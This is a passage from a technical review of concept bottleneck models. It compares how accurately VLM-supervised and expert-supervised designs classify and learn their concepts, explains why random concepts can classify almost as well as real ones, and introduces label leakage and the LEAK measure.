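The training sets contained 48,000 images for Shapes3d, 25,000 for CelebA and 4,800 for CUB. Debole and colleagues trained all the models sequentially except LaBo, which has no concept extractor to train. They trained each model five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They chose the training settings that gave the best class predictions on separate validation images. A user without concept labels would have to choose settings the same way, but other settings might have produced more accurate concepts.

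### Why the vocabulary was fixed, and what that cost

Published results for different CBMs are hard to compare because each design usually comes with its own vocabulary. In their survey *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) describe "a fragmented set of methodological choices". Debole and colleagues removed one of these differences by giving all five models the human-written vocabulary of each dataset. They only tidied the wording, for example by changing the CUB attribute "has_wing_color::white" to "white wing".

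This makes the comparison fairer. Every concept has a human label to check it against, and every bottleneck has the same number of concepts, so no model can classify better simply by having more scores. The researchers left out one design, Discover-then-Name CBM, because it finds its concepts before naming them and so cannot use a vocabulary chosen in advance.

To give every model the same concept vocabulary, Debole and colleagues switched off Label-free CBM's filter for poorly learned concepts, so its average concept score may include concepts that the original design would have dropped.

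Restricting every model to the same 112 concepts also lowers task scores on CUB. By Debole and colleagues' count, the published CUB vocabularies contained 370 concepts for Label-free CBM (the original paper gives 211), 723 for VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 for LaBo. Label-free CBM's task score was 0.68 with the smaller vocabulary, whereas the original paper reported an accuracy of 74.3%. Debole and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary lets more information about the class through the bottleneck.

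The smaller vocabulary probably does not explain the whole drop. The expert-supervised CBM scored 0.69 on CUB, while the sequential model of Koh and colleagues classified about 76% of the test birds correctly, though both used 112 concepts. These are different measures, but they usually give similar values when classes are of similar size, as in CUB. The small backbone may account for part of the difference.

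LaBo did worst on CUB, with a task score of 0.27. Debole and colleagues attribute this to its backbone, the only one not trained on CUB. LaBo also lost the largest share of its usual vocabulary. Its final layer may also hurt its score, because it gives every concept a positive weight, so a black wing can never count as evidence against a species.

### Task F1 and concept accuracy

Debole and colleagues measured class predictions with the F1 score and concept accuracy with an area under a curve, averaged over all concepts. A perfect model scores 1 on both measures.

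| Model | Shapes3d (task F1 / concept score) | CelebA (task F1 / concept score) | CUB (task F1 / concept score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-supervised CBM | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| LLaVA baseline | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

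On CelebA, every model has a task F1 of at least 0.95, and the three published VLM-supervised designs score higher on this measure than the expert-supervised CBM. However, their concept scores are between 0.32 and 0.41, compared with 0.75 for the expert-supervised CBM. A user who looked only at class predictions would choose Label-free CBM, although its concepts agree with the human labels much less than those of the expert-supervised CBM.

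On Shapes3d, Label-free CBM almost matches the expert-supervised CBM in finding red pills, at 0.96 against 0.99, but its concept score is only 0.31 against 0.99. The class depends on just two of the 42 concepts, "red object" and "pill shaped object". The final layer can classify accurately even if the predictions for both concepts are inaccurate, because it can use any combination of the 42 predictions that separates red pills from other objects.

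VLG-CBM and the LLaVA baseline failed at both tasks on Shapes3d. Shapes3d has ten object colours and four shapes, so a red pill should appear in about one picture in 40 if the combinations are equally common. If F1 is averaged over the two classes, a model that answered "no" for every picture would then score about 0.49, only slightly below the actual scores of 0.52 and 0.54.

VLG-CBM does much better on CUB, where its concept score of 0.79 is far above those of the other VLM-supervised models. Debole and colleagues credit Grounding DINO's labels, which agreed closely with the human labels on this dataset. So a VLM-supervised CBM can learn fairly accurate concepts when its labels are good. But VLG-CBM's task F1 was 0.60, below Label-free CBM's 0.68, so choosing between them by class predictions would have favored the model with much less accurate concepts.

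The backbone may also have helped VLG-CBM on CUB, because it had already learned to distinguish the 200 species, and most of the concepts can be inferred from the species. The LLaVA baseline had a similar advantage, since its concept layer receives the 200 outputs of a network trained to classify the species. The baseline still reached only 0.43, even though 92% of LLaVA's positive labels on CUB were correct, so neither a bird-trained backbone nor precise labels guarantee accurate concepts.

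### Two different areas under a curve

The concept scores in the table are puzzling. The 2025 preprint and the 2026 journal version both call the measure the area under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5. Label-free CBM's score of 0.31 would then mean that it usually ranks images without a concept above images that have it, and that reversing its rankings would raise the score to 0.69.

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off for answering "yes" drops step by step from a very strict value. The false-alarm rate is the share of images without the concept that the model wrongly marks as having it. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half.

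A precision-recall curve uses the same cut-offs but plots precision against recall. Random scores give an area under the curve close to the share of images that have the concept, so the chance level is low for rare concepts.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show a black wing, and a model gives every photograph a high, medium or low score.

| Photographs marked "yes" | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
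|---|---|---|---|
| high scores only | 40 of 100 = 0.40 | 60 of 900 = 0.07 | 40 of 100 = 0.40 |
| high and medium scores | 80 of 100 = 0.80 | 360 of 900 = 0.40 | 80 of 440 = 0.18 |
| all | 100 of 100 = 1.00 | 900 of 900 = 1.00 | 100 of 1,000 = 0.10 |

Joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.75. A common way to calculate the precision-recall area is to multiply each gain in recall by the precision at that step and add up the results:

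0.40 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.18 + 0.20 × 0.10 ≈ 0.25

The same scores therefore give an ROC area of 0.75 and a precision-recall area of 0.25. Both are better than chance, which is 0.5 and 0.10 respectively. The precision-recall area is much lower because black wings are rare, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more wrong "yes" answers than right ones.

### Evidence that the published scores are precision-recall areas

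In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues retested four of the five models on the same datasets to compare them with a new method that adds a few expert labels. They again reported an area under the ROC curve, but the values are very different from the earlier ones.

| Dataset and model | Concept score in the first study | ROC area in *Concepts Worth Having* |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d: expert-supervised CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 |
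| Shapes3d: LaBo | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Shapes3d: Label-free CBM | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Shapes3d: VLG-CBM | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| CelebA: expert-supervised CBM | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| CelebA: LaBo | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| CelebA: Label-free CBM | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| CelebA: VLG-CBM | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| CUB: expert-supervised CBM | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| CUB: LaBo | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| CUB: Label-free CBM | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| CUB: VLG-CBM | 0.79 | 0.91 |

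The difference probably comes from a change in the measure rather than from better models. The task F1 scores in the two studies differ by at most 0.03, and the scores for how far the models mix concepts together differ by at most 0.01, so the models seem to be the same or nearly the same. A simple reversal of the scores cannot explain the difference, because it would turn the expert-supervised CBM's 0.75 on CelebA into 0.25 instead of 0.93.

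A precision-recall area fits the figures much better. About 12% of the concept labels are positive in Shapes3d, 22% in CelebA and 20% in CUB. (*Concepts Worth Having* gives 14% for Shapes3d, but five true concepts out of 42 is 12%, so the paper may have swapped this figure with another dataset's.) Every concept score in the first study is above the positive share for its dataset, and the weakest scores are close to it. The black-wing example also produces the kind of differences seen between the two columns.

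Another clue is that the journal version reports the same kind of area for the VLMs' own labels, including 0.54 for LLaVA's on CelebA. For yes-or-no labels, the ROC area is the average of two shares: the share of images with a concept that the VLM marks "yes", and the share of images without it that the VLM marks "no". LLaVA's recall on CelebA, which is the first share, was 0.67, so if 0.54 were an ROC area, the second share would be 0.41. LLaVA would then have wrongly marked concepts in 59% of the images that lacked them, and only about a quarter of its positive labels would be correct, but their measured precision was 0.69.

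This suggests that the figure is not a ROC area, but does not show that it is a precision-recall area. For yes-or-no labels, the precision-recall area depends heavily on how one joins the few points on the curve. Neither version of the first study describes its concept score as a precision-recall area, so the precision-recall reading remains a well-supported inference.

### Which results survive

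The main result does not depend on which area under the curve the first study used. On Shapes3d, Label-free CBM nearly matches the expert-supervised CBM in task F1, but its concept ROC area is 0.72, compared with 0.99 for the expert-supervised model. On CelebA, the published VLM-supervised designs classify slightly better than the expert-supervised CBM, although their ROC areas are 0.62 to 0.68, compared with its 0.93. VLG-CBM remains an exception on CUB, with a ROC area of 0.91.

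A ROC area of 0.72 shows that the concept scores contain information about the concepts, though far less than the expert-supervised CBM's scores do. The low scores in the first study therefore don't mean that most of these concepts are worse than guesses. Those scores also aren't directly comparable across datasets, because the chance level varies. For example, 0.31 on Shapes3d is further above chance than 0.32 on CelebA.

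On CUB, LaBo and Label-free CBM both scored 0.25 in the first study, but their ROC areas are 0.66 and 0.45. This can happen because a precision-recall area depends most on the images with the highest scores, while a ROC area counts every pair of images equally. With a ROC area of 0.45, Label-free CBM ranks an image that has a concept below one that lacks it slightly more often than not. Yet its task F1 on CUB is about 0.68, nearly equal to the expert-supervised CBM's 0.69, while LaBo classifies far worse despite its higher ROC area.

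### How weak the link is

Debole and colleagues also conclude more broadly in the preprint that prediction performance and concept quality "are not strongly correlated", which the journal version changes to the slightly weaker "not strongly related". One model with a high task F1 and poor concepts is enough to show that good prediction performance does not guarantee good concepts. However, five models on three datasets provide limited evidence about whether the two usually increase together.

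The comparison is complicated because the models use different backbones. On CelebA, the two models with a ResNet-18 backbone both have a task F1 of 0.95, and the three that use CLIP score between 0.97 and 0.99. The VLM-supervised designs may therefore beat the expert-supervised CBM only because CLIP provides better features for this task. The two ResNet-18 models also happen to have the best concept scores, which makes it look as if better concepts lead to worse classification.

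Comparing models with the same backbone avoids this problem. The expert-supervised CBM and the LLaVA baseline share one on every dataset.

| Dataset | Task F1 (expert / LLaVA) | Concept score (expert / LLaVA) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.75 / 0.51 |
| CUB | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.43 |
| Shapes3d | 0.99 / 0.54 | 0.99 / 0.17 |

On CelebA and CUB, replacing human labels with LLaVA's makes the concepts much less accurate but barely affects class accuracy. On Shapes3d, both concept and class accuracy collapse. The comparison therefore supports the claim that models can classify accurately from inaccurate concepts on the first two datasets, but contradicts it on Shapes3d. The two models may also differ in how their final layers were trained, which could account for some of the results.

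The relationship between task F1 and concept accuracy also changes with the dataset when all five models are included. Debole and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which measure how closely two rankings of the models agree. The correlation appeared to be positive on Shapes3d and negative on CelebA. Ranking the five averages in the results table gives a correlation of about 0.87 on Shapes3d, 0.46 on CUB and −0.67 on CelebA.

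These correlations are too uncertain to establish a general rule. The study calculates each single-dataset correlation from 25 runs, five for each of five models, but runs of the same model give almost identical scores. The 25 runs therefore provide little more evidence than one run of each model would. On CelebA, the task scores also span only 0.04, so small differences between models determine the ranking.

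*Concepts Worth Having* adds a case where inaccurate concepts and poor classification do occur together. Its fourth dataset, Derma, contains about 10,000 images of skin lesions. The concepts are seven lesion types, and the task is to decide whether a lesion is malignant.

| Model on Derma | Task F1 | Concept ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-supervised CBM | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| LaBo | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.51 | 0.56 |
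| VLG-CBM | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Debole and colleagues chose Derma as a difficult case because CLIP's features do not separate types of skin lesion well. This may explain why the two scores fall together. If the features contain little information about the lesion, the final layer has little information to classify it with, whatever the concepts are called. On CelebA, CLIP's features probably contain plenty of information about the class, which can reach the final layer even through concept scores with the wrong names. Task F1 may therefore drop when the features are poor but not when the concepts fail to match their names.

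Better labels from newer VLMs might produce more models that classify accurately and have good concepts, as VLG-CBM's concept quality on CUB suggests. But training the final layer would still not penalise a concept score for measuring something other than the concept it is named after.

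## Why random concepts can classify almost as well as real ones

A final layer can classify well even when the concepts have no meaningful connection to the images, mostly for reasons of linear algebra. When researchers replaced the concept vocabulary with random letters, Roman-law terms or random directions in feature space, the models often lost only a few points of accuracy.

### Two linear layers act as one

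In the CLIP version of post-hoc CBM, LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, each concept score is a weighted sum of the backbone's features, apart from some rescaling. Let z be the list of an image's d features and W_c a matrix of weights with one row for each of the k concepts. The concept scores are then W_c z. The final layer multiplies them by its own matrix, W_F, which has one row per class, so the class scores are

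W_F (W_c z) = (W_F W_c) z = W z

The two matrices multiply into one, W, so the whole model is equivalent to a single linear classifier on the backbone's features. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls this the linearity problem. Label-free CBM's cubing step does not prevent it, because the cubing happens only in the training loss. VLG-CBM trains on yes-or-no labels, but it has the same problem because its final layer receives the raw concept scores rather than probabilities.

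Suppose a backbone produces only two features, a1 and a2, and the correct rule is to predict "goldfinch" when a1 − a2 is positive. The bottleneck has two concepts, "yellow belly" and "black wing", but their scores are arbitrary mixtures of the features:

c1 = a1 + 2a2

c2 = 3a1 + a2

The final layer needs weights w1 and w2 that turn these scores back into a1 − a2. Matching the amounts of a1 gives w1 + 3w2 = 1, and matching the amounts of a2 gives 2w1 + w2 = −1. The solution is w1 = −0.8 and w2 = 0.6:

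−0.8(a1 + 2a2) + 0.6(3a1 + a2) = a1 − a2

For an image with a1 = 2 and a2 = 1, the concept scores are 4 and 7, and the total is −3.2 + 4.2 = 1, which equals a1 − a2. The model applies the correct rule to every image. Its explanation for this image would be that the black wing was evidence for a goldfinch and the yellow belly was evidence against it, although neither score has anything to do with a wing or a belly. Ordinary training can find these weights because they minimise the classification error.

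The trick fails if there are too few independent concepts. If c2 were 2a1 + 4a2, it would be twice c1 and add no information. With c1 alone, the final layer can only rescale a1 + 2a2. If the two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best weight is −0.2, and the result explains a tenth of the variance in a1 − a2.

Tapli and colleagues conclude that a linear design makes the model's behaviour "independent of the concept set", which is true only if the set includes at least as many independent directions as there are features. With fewer, the concept set determines which combinations of features reach the final layer. The choice of concepts also matters when the final layer is sparse, because it can combine only a few concepts for each class.

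### How many random concepts are enough

Srivastava and colleagues worked out how quickly this restriction disappears as the vocabulary grows. They considered an untrained concept layer whose weights are random draws from a normal distribution. Their theorem limits how far a linear final layer on these random scores can fall short of any chosen linear classifier on the features. For one class score with feature weights w, the expected squared error E(k) satisfies

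E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d

E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the features along any direction. The factor 1 − k/d appears because k random directions in a space of d dimensions capture, on average, a share k/d of any fixed direction. In the example above, one random concept would capture half of the rule on average, but c1 captured only a tenth.

ResNet-18, a common backbone for CUB, produces 512 features. The bound falls to 78% of its starting value with the usual 112 concepts, to 28% with the 370 that Debole and colleagues counted for Label-free CBM, and to zero with the 723 they counted for VLG-CBM. The same algebra applies to a trained concept layer, whose weights are not random, if its directions are sufficiently different. A vocabulary of 723 concepts therefore need not restrict the classifier at all, unless a penalty on the final layer does.

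In practice, far fewer random concepts than features may be enough for classification. One reason is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), which shows that projecting points onto enough random directions nearly preserves all the distances between them, and that the number of directions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Images that are close together in feature space therefore stay close in the space of random concept scores, and distant images stay apart.

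Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a version of the lemma that covers every image the backbone could process, not just a finite dataset. This version assumes that the features lie on or near a smooth surface with m dimensions, where m is much smaller than d. Experiments support this assumption for common networks and datasets, but Schmalwasser and colleagues stress that it may not always hold. When it holds, the number of random concepts needed grows in proportion to m and only with the logarithm of d. Strongly curved surfaces require more concepts.

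Preserved distances show that the information survives, but a linear final layer might still be unable to use it. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore constructed a final layer that reproduces the original classifier exactly, under three stricter assumptions:

- The features lie in a flat m-dimensional subspace, so z = Us, where U is a fixed matrix and s is a list of m numbers.
- The original classifier, without a bottleneck, is linear up to the last step that turns class scores into probabilities.
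- The concept scores are c = σ(Pz), where P is a random matrix with k rows, k is at least m, and σ is a reversible function such as tanh.

The construction first undoes σ, which gives Pz, or PUs. The matrix PU has k rows and m columns, and because P is random, the columns are independent with probability 1. Multiplying by its pseudoinverse, written (PU)⁺, therefore recovers s exactly. Multiplying s by U gives back the original features, and the original classifier can then be applied to them:

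class scores = W_g U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c)

where W_g holds the original classifier's weights. In the two-feature example, one could add a third feature that always equals a1 + a2. There would be three features but only two independent directions, and two random concepts would still be enough.

The result is stronger than that of Srivastava and colleagues because k has to reach only m, not d. However, real features rarely lie exactly in a flat subspace, and a linear final layer cannot undo tanh. The construction also shows only that such a solution exists, and a trained final layer may classify well in some other way.

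### Tests with random directions, strings and phrases

Experiments found this pattern before the theory explained it. According to Srivastava and colleagues, Yan and colleagues showed in 2023 that a randomly chosen vocabulary could approach the accuracy of a carefully selected one as the number of concepts grew. In 2024, Midavaine and colleagues also obtained high accuracy with random projections while trying to reproduce the results of post-hoc CBM.

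Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the idea by drawing concept directions at random, scaling them to length 1 and training only the final layer. On CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the synthetic Elements dataset, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck as they added random concepts. They also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the backbone's features from the random scores, and its error fell steadily over the same range, as expected from the reconstruction argument. Post-hoc CBM, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM with real vocabularies did only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions.

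Tapli and colleagues varied the concept vocabulary. They used a ResNet-50 backbone on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and trained the concept layer to reproduce the image-text similarities of the VLM SAIL. One vocabulary was Label-free CBM's list of GPT-3 phrases for these classes. Another used words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "jurisprudential", and the third contained 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters. With linear layers, the model exceeded 85% accuracy even with the Roman-law terms or the random strings. The GPT-3 phrases gave about 88%, and a linear classifier on the backbone features alone gave 91.3%.

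These results are close to what the algebra predicts. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, fewer than either the 2,500 random strings or the 4,751 GPT-3 phrases, so neither vocabulary necessarily restricted the final layer much. The gap to the plain classifier may come from the sparsity penalty on the final layer or from concept directions that are too similar.

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) measured how accuracy depends on the number of random concepts. They made phrases of one to five random dictionary words, used CLIP's text vectors for these phrases as concept directions, and trained a linear final layer on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. CLIP's image vectors had 512 entries.

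| Random phrases in the bottleneck | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5% |
| 16 | 72.0% |
| 32 | 84.0% |
| 64 | 89.8% |
| 128 | 91.3% |
| 512 | 92.6% |
| No bottleneck | 94.6% |

With 64 phrases, an eighth of the number of features, accuracy is within five points of the classifier without a bottleneck, even though the bound of Srivastava and colleagues would still be at 88% of its starting value. The bound concerns the exact value of each class score, but a correct prediction only requires the right class to score highest, which takes few directions with ten classes. With 8 phrases, the model loses about 31 points, so a small bottleneck does limit how well random concepts can classify.

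### What a random-concept control can show

Tapli and colleagues propose that every CBM should be tested with both a relevant and an irrelevant vocabulary. Wang and Paschke turn this comparison into a number, the semantic improvement over random concepts (SIR):

SIR = (accuracy with real concepts − accuracy with random concepts) / accuracy with random concepts

One experiment compared LaBo's phrases with random ones on five datasets. Both versions had the same number of concepts on each dataset and no sparsity penalty.

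| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | LaBo's phrases | No bottleneck | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% | 3.6% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% | 6.9% |
| CUB | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 24.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% | 1.6% |

Real phrases give less than three points more accuracy than random ones on three of the datasets, but about 13 more on CUB. Bird species differ in small details, which probably account for little of the variation in CLIP's general-purpose features. Phrases about bills and plumage may point towards those details more often than random phrases do. Schmalwasser and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for real concepts on CUB, but they used a different backbone and drew their random directions evenly across the feature space.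 The text vectors of random phrases may resemble one another, so 400 of them could cover less of that space than 400 random directions.

If random concepts do as well as real ones, the model's accuracy is no evidence that its concepts mean anything. Higher accuracy with real phrases shows that their text vectors help tell the classes apart, but not that each score measures what its phrase describes. The score for "yellow belly" might be high for any yellow bird. In tests by Selvaraj and colleagues, CLIP's raw scores on CUB agreed poorly with human labels, even though they were enough to identify about three quarters of the birds.

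### The true rule in place of the learned final layer

Random concepts can classify well because training adapts the final layer to whatever scores it receives. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured this effect on the Elements dataset by replacing the learned final layer with the best rule for mapping true concept values to classes. They could write down this rule because each of the dataset's 36 classes is defined by its concepts. If the concept scores are accurate, the rule should classify well without any training.

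| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned final layer | Class accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

All four models classify almost perfectly with a learned final layer. When the true rule replaces it, only the model trained on randomly corrupted labels keeps its accuracy, and the one trained on Grounding DINO's labels barely exceeds the 0.03 expected from guessing. The learned final layer therefore compensated for inaccurate concepts.

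A model can fail the test for reasons other than the meaning of its concepts. The rule only works with scores on the right scale, so a model could fail because a concept's score is always too low, even if that score ranks the images correctly. This may be part of the problem with Grounding DINO, which rarely gave positive labels on this dataset. The test also requires a known rule from concepts to classes, which few real datasets have.

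### Accuracy at a fixed number of effective concepts

Random concepts classify well only when there are many of them, so one response is to compare models when each class depends on just a few concepts. Yan and colleagues used a smaller vocabulary. Srivastava and colleagues object that a small vocabulary may leave out important concepts, and that Yan's model had a dense final layer, so every prediction depended on the whole list. They kept the large vocabulary and limited how many concepts each class could use.

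Their measure is the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer. With C classes and k concepts,

NEC = (1/C) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[W_F(i, j) ≠ 0]

where i runs over the classes, j runs over the concepts, and the bracket counts 1 for each non-zero weight and 0 otherwise. If three classes use 4, 5 and 6 concepts, the NEC is 5.

To compare two CBMs, one trains each model's concept layer as usual, then fits its final layer with a penalty on the weights, strengthening the penalty until the NEC falls to a chosen value, such as 5. The model's score is its class accuracy at that NEC, which Srivastava and colleagues call ANEC-5 when the value is 5. They also report ANEC-avg, the average accuracy over several NEC values.

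On five benchmarks, VLG-CBM outperformed existing methods by 4.27% to 51.09% in ANEC-5 and by a smaller margin, 0.45% to 29.78%, in ANEC-avg. This fits the theory, since the choice of concepts should matter less when each class can use more of them.

The penalty lowers accuracy with random concepts. In Wang and Paschke's CIFAR-10 experiments, 60 random phrases reached 89.2% without a penalty, 84.5% with a weak one and 37.3% at a strength of 0.8. Post-hoc CBM with concepts from ConceptNet still reached 85.9% at the same nominal strength, with an NEC of 5, though the comparison is only rough because the two experiments used slightly different penalties. The penalty also grows with the size of the weights, and random phrases may need larger weights because their scores separate the classes less clearly. Some of their drop in accuracy may therefore come from the size of the weights rather than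 the number of concepts.

Some tasks need a stricter limit on concepts per class than others. Label-free CBM's final layer keeps 25 to 35 concepts per class, and on CIFAR-10, 32 random phrases were enough for 84.0% accuracy. Training a sparse final layer can also select which concepts each class uses. The best five of a thousand random concepts should separate a class better than five fixed in advance, so a low NEC is less restrictive when the vocabulary is large.

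A single concept score can also work as a class detector, even when the NEC is low. Because VLG-CBM checks each training image only for its own class's concepts, a concept on just one species' list, such as "rufous crown", can get a positive label only in photographs of that species. The concept layer can therefore learn to recognise the species by any feature, and the final layer needs only that concept's score to identify the class. Accuracy could be perfect at an NEC of 1 even if the score had nothing to do with a crown. So VLG-CBM's high ANEC-5 may reflect accurate concepts, class information in its labels, or both.

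Wang and Paschke limit the number of concepts by replacing the single bottleneck with a tree. The tree first separates animals from vehicles, for example, and then one group of animals from another. Each branching point has its own short list of concepts, and a class depends mainly on the lists along its path. On CIFAR-10, with 60 concepts in total and an NEC of about 7, the tree reached 91.6% accuracy with real phrases and 76.5% with random ones.

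The tree made random concepts less useful without making the real ones accurate. It correctly classified a photograph of a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk, but one of the highest-scoring concepts at the first branching point was "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke suspect that CLIP associated this phrase with the word "clean" in the name of the lift.

### A non-linear concept layer

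Tapli and colleagues instead change the concept layer so that it no longer merges with the final layer into one linear map. First, the VLM scores every training image for every concept, and the researchers rescale the scores using their mean and standard deviation. A small network then learns to reproduce these scores from the backbone's features by minimising the squared error. The network has two linear layers with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between them. Finally, a linear layer learns to predict the class from the network's concept scores.

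On ImageNet100, switching from GPT-3 phrases to random strings lowered the non-linear model's accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points, but barely changed the linear model's. Accuracy with random strings also varied more between the ten training runs. The non-linear model reached about 85% with GPT-3 phrases, so it must still have reached around 60% with random strings. Guessing among 100 classes would give 1%, so the ReLU only partly prevents the model from classifying with meaningless concepts.

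The ReLU lowers accuracy somewhat even when the concepts are relevant. To recover the lost accuracy, Tapli and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Their final layer learns from both the correct classes and the class scores of a linear classifier that works directly on the backbone's features.

| Concept layer, with GPT-3 phrases | Without distillation | With distillation |
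|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Non-linear | 82.3% | 85.6% |

The researchers argue that the ReLU forces predictions "to genuinely pass through the concept space". However, the ReLU only keeps the layers before it from merging with those after it. If h is the ReLU's output, the concept scores are W_2 h, where W_2 is the second linear layer, and the class scores are W_F W_2 h, where W_F is the final layer. W_F and W_2 still multiply into one matrix. If there are at least as many independent concepts as numbers in h, the final layer can compute any weighted sum of h, whatever the concepts are called.

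The earlier example still works with a ReLU. Suppose the first layer and the ReLU produce four numbers: a1 when it is positive and otherwise 0, −a1 when that is positive and otherwise 0, and the same two for a2. Call them h1 to h4. Then

h1 − h2 − h3 + h4 = a1 − a2

If the four concept scores are arbitrary but independent mixtures of h1 to h4, a linear final layer can unmix them and recover the correct rule exactly, as it did with c1 and c2.

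The vocabulary still matters in this design because the first layer learns from the VLM's scores. Scores for relevant phrases probably lead it to learn features that help separate the classes, while scores for random strings are a poorer target. This would explain the 25-point loss even if no score matches the concept it is named after. Random strings are also an easy test case, because a realistic vocabulary is relevant to the images even when its scores are wrong. The entropy score that Tapli and colleagues propose for rejecting irrelevant vocabularies before training has the same limitation.

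Class accuracy cannot show whether a CBM's concept names fit their scores, whatever the model's design. If we shuffle the names in a trained CBM, so that the score once called "yellow belly" is now called "black wing", every prediction stays the same because the final layer receives only the scores. A non-linear concept layer can make the features harder to reconstruct, but it provides no check on whether a name fits its score.

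Distillation may make the problem worse because it trains the final layer to imitate a classifier that uses no concepts. Tapli and colleagues thought the distilled models' highest-scoring concepts looked relevant, but they did not establish whether these models encode label information outside the declared concepts. Testing this requires measuring how much information the concept scores contain about the class beyond what the true concept values would provide.

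## Label information hidden in concept scores

Leakage is information about the class that a concept score contains beyond what the concept's true value provides. It can occur even when the score matches its concept. Leakage usually raises class accuracy and may leave concept accuracy unchanged, so it cannot be detected from either figure.

### Why 0.73 and 0.70 can mean different things

Suppose a model predicts CelebA's "gender" label, and one of its concepts is "young". For young faces, the concept score is 0.73 if the photograph shows a man and 0.70 if it shows a woman. With a cut-off of 0.5, both scores mean "yes", and both are correct. But the final layer receives the score itself. If it multiplies the score by 100 and subtracts 71.5, it gets 1.5 for the men and −1.5 for the women, which separates the two groups perfectly.

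The explanation would list "young" as the reason for the prediction, although the men and women are equally young. Correcting scores would also cause errors. If a user set a woman's score to 1 to confirm that she is young, the total would rise to 28.5, and the model would confidently predict "male".

The concept loss does little to prevent this. It pushes the score of every young face towards 1, but it doesn't require two young faces to get the same score. For a young face, the loss is 0.36 at a score of 0.70 and 0.31 at 0.73. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) makes the general point that training only requires each score to reveal its concept. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole image and still meet that requirement.

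In one of their experiments on Shapes3d, the task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts covered only its colour and size, which carry almost no information about shape. An ordinary CBM still named the shape correctly every time, and its concept accuracy was also 100%. A version with a strict penalty on extra information named the shape correctly only 30% of the time, with four shapes to choose from. The ordinary CBM's colour and size scores must also have contained information about shape.

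### How the information gets into the scores

The information can come from anything in the image that correlates with the class. In an illustration by Debole and colleagues, a photograph contains the name of a basketball team, and the model encodes the name in the score for "young" because the name helps to predict "male".

The training method determines how easily class information enters the concept scores and influences the final layer. In joint training, the task loss can add class information to the scores directly. Sequential training prevents this, but the scores still come from features that contain class information, and the final layer learns to use any that reaches the scores. An independently trained final layer never learns to use small differences between scores, because it is trained only on true concept values.

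Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM use sequential training. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) therefore expect label-free designs to leak like other sequential CBMs, which leak about as much as jointly trained ones. VLM supervision can add class information earlier, through the concept labels. For example, the prompt for the LLaVA baseline included the class name.

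Researchers first demonstrated leakage in CBMs trained on human concept labels. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025), Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that a final layer can exploit extra information in continuous concept scores. They also found less leakage when they rounded the scores to yes or no. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed a model that uses yes-or-no concepts, predicts each one in light of the others, and sends class information the concepts lack through a separate channel.

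### The LEAK score

Debole and colleagues measured leakage by extending an older test, which checks how well a model can predict the class from concepts known to be irrelevant to it. Their LEAK score requires true concept labels and takes four steps:

1. Calculate the correlation between each true concept and the class, and sort the concepts from the weakest correlation to the strongest.
2. Take the first ℓ concepts in this order. Train one linear classifier to predict the class from their true values and another to predict it from the model's scores.
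3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 on test images from the second's. The difference is gap_ℓ.
4. Repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to k, the total number of concepts, and average the gaps, counting negative ones as zero.

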